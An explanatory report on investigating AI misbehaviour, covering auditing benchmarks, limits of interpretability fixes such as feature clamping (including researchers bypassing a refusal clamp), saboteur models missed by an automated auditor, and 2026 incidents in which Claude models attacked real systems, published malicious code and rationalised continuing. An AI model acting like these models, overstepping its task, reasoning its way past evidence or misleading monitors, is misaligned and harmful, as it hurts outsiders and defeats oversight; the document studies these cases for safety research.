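Scoring rules can reward overconfidence too. AuditBench has no penalty for wrong guesses, so an agent should always use all ten. If every successful list from an agent with chat alone contained exactly one correct guess, only about 3.6% of its guesses would be right. (The true share could be higher, since some guesses may describe real quirks that the researchers hadn't planted.) Suppose instead that a correct diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one cost c points and "I don't know" earned nothing. An agent that gives its diagnosis a probability p of being right should then answer only if:

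p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, an agent should name a cause only if it is more than 80% sure. That value seems to better reflect the harm a wrong diagnosis would do in an incident.

These tests don't show whether the agents were more confident when they were right. Researchers could find out by asking the agents for a probability with each diagnosis. If the agents were well calibrated, about 90% of the diagnoses they gave a 90% probability would be correct. Barez and colleagues recommend requiring calibrated confidence from automated tools, and consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence. They also warn that language models may report mostly positive results or adjust an explanation to what the user seems to want. An agent that knows its team suspects concealment could therefore make the team's bias worse.

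### When the answer key is a published paper

Researchers can also test an agent on circuits that people have already explained, without planting anything. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses. Their agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but on closer inspection they found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

The published explanation used to grade an agent may itself be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. An agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader that trusted the published label would have marked the agent wrong for noticing the discrepancy.

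The agent may also remember the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for the sentences with John and Mary, it could list the attention heads and their functions without running an experiment. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during its investigation, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For another task it could guess an algorithm close to the published one. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guarded against this by choosing an auditor that didn't know about the hidden-goal test.)

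Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its experimental results by mixing them with scrambled versions. Accuracy fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mix was scrambled, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Below that level accuracy changed little, perhaps because the agent could still see the real pattern or because it was relying on memory. The agent also did no better overall than the same language model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step. That comparison covered only final answers, so it did not take into account that the agent had tested its hypotheses.

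Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score groupings of heads from −1 to 1. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The check can reveal a bad grouping, but it doesn't test whether the English description of a group is true.

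### How planted problems differ from real incidents

Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, which Sheshadri and colleagues note may be more diffuse. The failure rate also depends on how researchers plant the problem. Across all the tools, agents failed in 48.7% of runs on the easiest type of AuditBench model and 77.8% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.

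Real incidents may be easier to investigate in some ways, because the transcript already shows what the model did and the model may not have been trained to hide its motives. But in AuditBench and the hidden-goal test, the agent can count on there being one planted answer to find. A real deletion could result from several causes, or from a simple mistake such as misreading a file name, and an agent used to finding hidden motives might report a hidden motive anyway. Because every model in these two tests has a planted problem, neither test measures how often an agent would accuse a harmless model.

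The 2025 failure rates may also be out of date for the best current agents. Tan and colleagues found that agents based on more capable models generally did better on their benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of ability). However, a more capable agent may also be better at defending a wrong diagnosis.

### What many runs can add

A company can compare tools fairly by starting any number of agents from the same point, whereas human investigators can't repeat a test once they have learned the answer. Agents can also search far more widely than people can. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review many of the transcripts it flagged.

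If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the cause, ten runs would find it at least once 75% of the time:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. A vote could easily pick the wrong one, because runs of the same agent share assumptions. If 13 of 100 runs named the true cause, 40 named concealment and the rest each named a different cause, concealment would win. The investigators would do better to collect every distinct explanation and test each against the others.

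*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) shows that an automated auditor can find a problem and then leave it out of its summary. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it from auditors, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, but its overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which contained other bad behaviour.

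A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. Five models are too few to show whether his confidence was well calibrated, and he was looking for sabotage, not its cause. But he identified the other two saboteurs from conversations that the automated auditor had flagged and then left out of its conclusions.

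## Does suppressing a feature remove the cause of the behaviour?

Once investigators have blamed a feature for an incident, the obvious fix is to suppress that feature whenever the model runs. This can stop the behaviour on every prompt they test without removing its cause, so a fix that works is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it seems.

### What the fixes change

Suppose the investigators blame the coding agent's "concealment" feature, which has strength z and direction d in the SAE's dictionary. They can change the activation h in three ways:

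ablation: h_new = h − z d

clamping: h_new = h + (c − z) d

steering: h_new = h + α d

Clamping holds the feature at a fixed strength c on every token, and c can be set high to encourage a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Steering adds the same amount α regardless of the feature's original strength z. If z = 3 and α = −5, steering leaves −2 units of the feature's direction, although an SAE feature's strength is never negative in an ordinary run.

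All three leave the model's weights unchanged, so the behaviour may return as soon as somebody turns the fix off. Researchers can also permanently edit the weights in the layer where they think the mechanism is, but that edit can still be in the wrong place.

Suppressing a feature can reduce the tested behaviour without removing its cause. Suppose the agent has a habit of getting clean test results by any means. In 100 reruns, it deletes the test 60 times and hard-codes the expected answer 5 times. With the feature suppressed, it deletes the test 4 times and hard-codes the answer 45 times. Investigators who count only deletions see a drop of 93%, but the number of bad runs has fallen only from 65 to 49. They would notice this if they also counted the other behaviours that each possible cause predicts.

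### Editing a fact where the model stores it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edit works best in the layer where the model stores the information, which seems a reasonable expectation. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

To locate a fact, they added noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that the model lost the answer. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

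tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_normal − p_noised)

If restoring those layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.46, the tracing effect would be about 0.5.

For the edits they mainly used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability p of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

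edit score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

This may be partly because almost every edit worked. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was also weak when they scored the edits on paraphrases, or located the facts by setting activations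 to zero.

They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some of them do, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. They conclude that finding where a model carries a fact is a different question from finding where best to change it, not that tracing is wrong. Researchers often use a successful edit to confirm that they have located a mechanism, and these results undermine that practice. However, facts are much simpler than an agent's decisions, and GPT-J is small by current standards.

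### How later layers compensate

A model can also compensate for an ablation while it runs, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

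For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer with the fall in that score after the ablation. The fall should be at least as large as the contribution, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing information. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

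If a layer contributes 4 points to the score for "delete", ablating it might therefore lower the score by only 1.2 points. Investigators who measured only this fall would underestimate the layer's role in the original run. They might also reject a correct diagnosis because suppressing the true cause hardly changed the behaviour.

Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. But they ablated whole layers and did not establish whether models repair the loss of a single feature in the same way.

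Layers can also counteract each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The two layers' contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the later contribution cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers strengthened a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction also grew.

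Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs extreme strengths because the next layer may cancel much of the effect of moderate steering. They didn't test this explanation by steering. If it is right, a moderate intervention may fail even when it targets the right feature, and one strong enough to work may also disturb other behaviour.

### A refusal clamp that researchers could get around

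In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) tested whether a successful clamp removes a behaviour or only blocks one way of producing it. They started with 24 harmful requests that a model normally answered but refused when they clamped a set of refusal features.

They then used full access to the model's activations to search for small further changes that would stop the refusals while the clamp remained on. They succeeded for 23 of the 24 requests, and for all 43 requests from a second collection. The clamped features stayed fairly close to their set values. But a response that doesn't refuse may still not comply, and the new response was close to the model's original answer in only 15 of the 24 cases and 19 of the 43.

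Cui and colleagues also split each change into parts and applied the parts separately. The part in the SAE's reconstruction error alone worked almost as well as the whole change. The parts that altered the clamped features or other visible features mostly failed. A team watching only the feature list would have seen little sign that the fix had stopped working.

The researchers had to search for the small changes that restored compliance. As with parasite features, a useful control would be to check whether equally small changes could produce an unrelated response just as easily. The results are good evidence that the model could still comply by another route despite the clamp, but they don't show how often ordinary prompts would cause this.

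### One feature, different effects

Suppressing a feature can also have different effects in different situations. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then measured how well these changes agreed:

C = average over all pairs of contexts of cos(Δ_i, Δ_j)

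Δ_i is the list of score changes in context i. If C is close to 1, removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction.

The researchers selected features that were active in at least 90% of examples of tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule stated in the prompt. Of 239 selections across three SAEs, only three had a consistent effect in one direction. Features about the country a city is in showed more structure, but at most 14 of 1,167 in any one SAE had a consistent effect in one direction.

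The features still mattered, because ablating nine of them together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similar sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues explain that a feature involved in copying has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its activation shows that the model is copying, but its effect depends on what there is to copy. The study covers one layer of one small model, and many features didn't fit any of its categories.

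The coding agent's "concealment" feature could work similarly. If it helps the agent carry out whatever step it has planned, suppressing it would prevent a deletion in the incident transcript and a legitimate repair in another transcript.

Investigators can instead choose features by their effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features steer much better when their associated words match their effect on the model's text than when the words match only the text that activates them. Features of the latter kind steered poorly even when they looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour don't give the best steering on their own, and it suggests including related features that each capture part of the same concept.

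### Steering compared with simpler methods

Even a well-chosen feature may be a worse tool than an instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

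score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0. The averages for some of the methods were:

| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| Steering direction trained for the task | 0.543 |
| Steering by the difference between average activations | 0.239 |
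| Steering by an SAE feature | 0.165 |

With every steering method, the models followed instructions less well as steering got stronger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels partly explain the low SAE score, since steering with a mislabelled feature adds the wrong concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled each feature by matching its activations to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. On several of these sites, steering with the relabelled features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. That was far above the original SAE result and the simple difference of averages, but still below prompting.

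Prompting also improved with the new concepts, so they may have been easier, and the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier concepts alone wouldn't explain why the gap between steering and prompting in the concept ratings had mostly closed. They still describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

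Both studies tested adding a concept, while incident investigators usually want to remove a behaviour, so the scores don't apply directly to their work. The scores still give investigators a reason to try a plain instruction before suppressing a feature.

### The toxic persona feature

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a more successful example. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For instance, when a user needed money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

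In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared feature activations before and after such training, using 44 prompts and an SAE with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features whose activation had increased, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Steering towards the strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before tests of their answers revealed a problem.

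In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment fully. The feature was useful for diagnosis and as an early warning, but a team could have tried this retraining without knowing about the feature. Like clamping a feature, retraining may suppress a behaviour without removing its cause, so it needs the same checks.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering towards one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never had this effect in the three models where the team tried them. Steering could also reduce misalignment in retrained models to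 about 1%.

But suppressing the feature that best caused misalignment didn't consistently correct Qwen or Gemma 2 across medical, legal and security training. The size of a feature's increase during training didn't predict its steering effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature causes misalignment in the same way the training did. A feature that can produce a behaviour may therefore have had little to do with a particular case of it.

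The team also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Removing every text that activates a suspicious feature could therefore discard a lot of harmless data and miss what made the training harmful.

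### The cost of a wrong fix and the case for a quick one

Side effects begin as soon as a company applies a fix. Suppose that out of 10,000 tasks a day, the coding agent wrongly deletes a test in 50 and has a good reason to delete a file in 2,000. Suppressing the feature prevents 40 of the wrong deletions but also blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, so 100 other tasks fail. The fix is worthwhile only if a wrongly deleted test does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a failed task.

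A behaviour that returns can do more damage than it did at first. The company may have given the agent access to more important systems because it believed the problem was solved, and people may have stopped checking its work.

Closing the investigation too early is costly because nobody is then looking for the real cause. Suppose the investigators are 60% sure of their diagnosis. The fix would pass their tests 95% of the time if they are right, and 60% of the time if they are wrong, since suppressing a general "remove this" feature also prevents deletions. After the fix passes:

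P(diagnosis correct | fix passes) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 70%

If they close the case at this point, they have a three in ten chance of having blamed the wrong mechanism.

A quick fix can still be the right choice, because the search for the cause may take months and may fail. If the search takes 60 days, a fix that prevents 40 wrong deletions a day prevents 2,400 in the meantime, even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The company could also instruct the agent not to delete tests, or remove its permission to delete them. These measures are easier to understand than a clamp and don't depend on a feature's label. Steering makes more sense when the model ignores instructions and there is no single action to block.

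The investigators can preserve the evidence by keeping an unmodified copy of the agent in an isolated test environment. They can use this copy to test rival explanations and then to judge a deeper repair, such as correcting faulty training data and retraining the model. The repair has probably removed the cause if the retrained agent, with the suppression turned off, neither deletes tests nor hard-codes answers on tasks where the original copy still does both.

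## What did interpretability evidence show in the cyber incidents of 2026?

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic examined activations from two of the models to help work out why. It found weak hints that Claude Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. The firmest conclusions about the incidents came from experiments that changed the transcripts.

### What the models did

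All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve a secret called the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. After the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine, the model searched for it on the internet and broke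 into an unrelated company's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outsiders after trying and failing to abort its task, but Anthropic has studied that case less closely.

### The account that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first explanation, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, before it had found the Opus 4.6 case. It called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed about their internet access and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

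The July account was based on the models' chain of thought, not on interpretability. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic treated that conclusion as a report of what the model believed. The account was plausible because it was a clear story that fitted the transcript, and a mechanistic account can be plausible for the same reason.

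In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier account and acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The two problems in the new account are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. This changes what needs fixing, because better-isolated tests would have prevented these incidents but wouldn't make a model reason more fairly about its surroundings.

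In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. That evidence also looks weaker now. When the researchers later reran the model from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of the runs.

The chain of thought misled an automated monitor as well as people. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%.

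### Unwritten doubts

For the September assessment, Anthropic used two tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations represented. One was the NLA, which describes activations in English but often confabulates. The other was the template lens, or T-lens, which compares an activation h with a template for a particular word w:

t_w = average activation just before w in a large body of text

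score(h, w) = how strongly h resembles t_w

A high score for "perhaps" means the activation looks like those that usually come before "perhaps", even if the model writes something else. The tool gives only a score for each word, so it can't show what the model was uncertain about.

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, words like "probably" and "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model hadn't written any hedges at those positions. At the control's rate, about 70% of the raised scores would have occurred anyway.

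The extra signals could be doubts about whether the environment was simulated that Mythos 5 didn't write down. They could also reflect the kind of sentence it was writing, because a statement that the environment is simulated is a guess about something the model can't observe directly, and people often hedge guesses. The control shows that the scores are somewhat higher than in comparable text, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. That would require sentences in which Mythos 5 made an equally uncertain guess about something else, such as which software a server was running.

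There was a second hint in the NLA text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the NLA text contained a signal that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page for the payment company Stripe, while the NLA text described a real Stripe page that had just loaded. Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text contained the word "real" or expressed doubt about the simulation, so the NLA wasn't just repeating what the model had written nearby.

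If the NLA is right, the model had information that contradicted its reasoning, but that wouldn't show that it used the information or drew a conclusion from it. The page did come from Stripe, and its contents would naturally affect the activations. "Real" could also mean only that a working page had loaded instead of an error message. Inferring a hidden belief from such a signal is the same reverse inference that misled neuroscientists, unless we know how often the signal appears without the belief.

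Anthropic doesn't report that rate, but it could be measured in the company's later experiments, which put Mythos 5 through simulated versions of the exercise. There, the model was right when it called the environment simulated. If the NLA text carried the same signal in 2% of those statements, the signal would be about nine times as common in the incident, which would be hard to dismiss. If the rate were 15%, the incident's 19% would mean very little.

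### Signs of rationalisation

The researchers also stopped the transcripts at various points, inserted a question and ran the NLA on the model's answer. They looked at 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), they found a stable signal of rationalisation, that is, of the model constructing reasons to do what it was going to do anyway. To count as stable, the signal had to appear on at least ten tokens of the answer in at least three of five NLA samples.

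One NLA text described an answer as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may be a fair summary of the answer itself. The model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its task afterwards. An honest but mistaken model would produce the same kind of answer.

Requiring agreement between samples removes one-off confabulations but not repeated ones. Anthropic reports no comparison group for Mythos 5. A good comparison group would be answers from a real simulation in which the model correctly argued that it could continue. If 4% of those answers also carried the signal, the signal would not be evidence of whether the model was honest.

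The researchers asked the internal research model whether it would go on if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The NLA gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable signal in the comparison group, which consisted of answers where the model acknowledged that its targets were real and chose to stop.

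This could mean that the model knew better and made up an excuse. The comparison at least shows that the NLA doesn't find rationalisation in every answer about stopping or continuing. However, 10 in 210 is a low rate, so a small comparison group could easily contain none by luck. Anthropic doesn't give the group's size. If it had 15 answers and the true rate were the same, the chance of finding no signals would be:

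(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%

With 60 answers the chance would be about 5%. A larger group still wouldn't rule out the innocent explanation, because a model that stops has no need to justify continuing, so the NLA would have no such justification to describe. The evidence again lacks a comparison with answers that justify continuing when continuing is fine.

In the internal research model's original transcript, the NLA gave a consistent rationalisation signal at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the internal analyses of its reasoning found no evidence that it was withholding doubts. A null result from these tools is also weak evidence, but it means the case for hidden doubts depends mainly on the evidence from Mythos 5.

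Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal beliefs. It regards agreement between the NLA and the template lens as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept. This is reasonable, but both tools read the same model's activations, so they could both be picking up the same harmless property of the text.

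Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the models' answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust looks somewhat less justified after July, when the researchers took single statements at face value. By September, they were comparing what the models said under different conditions.

### Changing the evidence in front of the model

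One of these comparisons tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

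The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model often ignored it. In a fairer comparison, the model treated the evidence as simulated in 72% of its actions, while its copies did so for at most 21% of the outputs. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because the prompt had told the original model that it had no internet access. But a model weighing evidence fairly should become less sure of this as signs of the real internet accumulate. Mythos 5 became more sure instead. About 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

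In resampling experiments, the researchers edited the transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue from there, to see whether the edit changed its next actions. They did this for three models:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet is real | Says it may be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acts outside the sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
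| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fall to 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before the action | Stops in 90% of runs, compared with 0% without a reminder |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stops in 40% of runs |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | Backs off in 100% of runs instead of 5.5% |
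| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | Acts against it in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | Acts against it in 23% of runs |

The first row is the most informative: hints meant to make Mythos 5 doubt the simulation changed what it wrote but left its behaviour much the same. If it had attacked only because it believed in the simulation, that doubt should have reduced the attacks. Even after the explicit statement that the host was real, it searched for some simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

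Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. Its problem was that it usually assumed it had permission. Attributing all the incidents to the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation would have led to the wrong fix for Opus 4.7.

These experiments have weaknesses. The edited transcripts still contained everything the model had already done, so some of the bad behaviour may have been a continuation of earlier steps. When a run continued for several turns, another Claude model invented the tool outputs, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader affects both conditions.

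Most of Anthropic's September account doesn't depend on interpretability evidence. The transcripts show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it dismissed, hints that the situation was real changed its words but not its actions, and clear instructions worked best when they were recent. Interpretability matters mainly for the conclusion that the model's statements concealed doubts, which also has some behavioural support. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to denying any risk in 56% of cases. But the new question could have prompted a new argument that changed its estimate, so the contradictory answers don't necessarily mean that it hid a settled belief.

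### The search for a cause in training

Biased reasoning describes how the models behaved but does not explain where the tendency came from. Anthropic looked for the origin in its training data and past models and found no single root cause.

It did find milder examples. Classifiers flagged biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and in 2.0% towards the end. In most of these, the model found reasons not to follow a rule, for instance that the tests wouldn't check it. In about 0.025% of all episodes, it excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. In some of these tasks, faults in the training environment had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right about the simulations, and Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulations may make models assume too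 readily that they are in one.

The trend during training doesn't fit well with the explanation that the model carried a habit from training into the real world. If training had rewarded such excuses, they should have become more common, but they became rarer as training went on. The mild forms may also have little to do with what happened in the incident. Anthropic says it doesn't understand why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models.

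The researchers had more success with a possible remedy. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the model was rewarded for accepting failure. It released the version without these tasks, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers further trained a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2 before this training and 2.8 after it. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The tasks seem to help even though nobody has located the fault, much as harmless examples suppressed emergent misalignment without correcting the original data.

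### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A separate incident in July involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given the models internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise, ten of which included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

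AISI was more careful than Anthropic from the start in its claims about what the model believed. It wrote in August that it couldn't yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

Both organisations published fuller investigations on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence it would take to stop the attack. They edited the summary that the model receives when its transcript becomes too long to keep in full, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, and in separate runs asked it about the situation.

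With about four clarifications, the model more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This behaviour seems more persistent than that in Anthropic's experiment, where one explicit line ended the uploads by the original route. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output and AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work.

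Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer's repository contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which Mythos 5 cited in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers have such files too. All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and it closely resembles what Anthropic found in the PyPI case. They relied on behaviour, chain of thought and answers to questions, so their agreement with Anthropic doesn't depend on an NLA or a template lens.

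But the size of the gap between what models say and what they do depends on how the question is worded. Six of seven models often answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, and attacked anyway. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the PyPI incident, but slightly closer to the assigned task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

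### Why newer models behaved better

AISI also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement had been smaller in Anthropic's own simulations, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

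Judging by the September assessment and AISI's investigation, Anthropic and AISI differ in emphasis more than they contradict each other about the reason for the improvement. XenoSpectrum reports this as a disagreement, in which Anthropic suggests better alignment training and AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Anthropic wrote in September that additional alignment tasks "may account for some of the improvement". Järviniemi and colleagues don't deny this, but say they can't confidently credit better alignment, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs.

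Anthropic raised the concern in its September assessment that a model that correctly recognises a simulation may attack more readily because no real person would be hurt, making it look worse than it is. A model may also look better than it is if it recognises an alignment test and behaves more cautiously than usual. The same simulated exercise can produce both errors, so a low attack rate is hard to interpret even when the test seems realistic.

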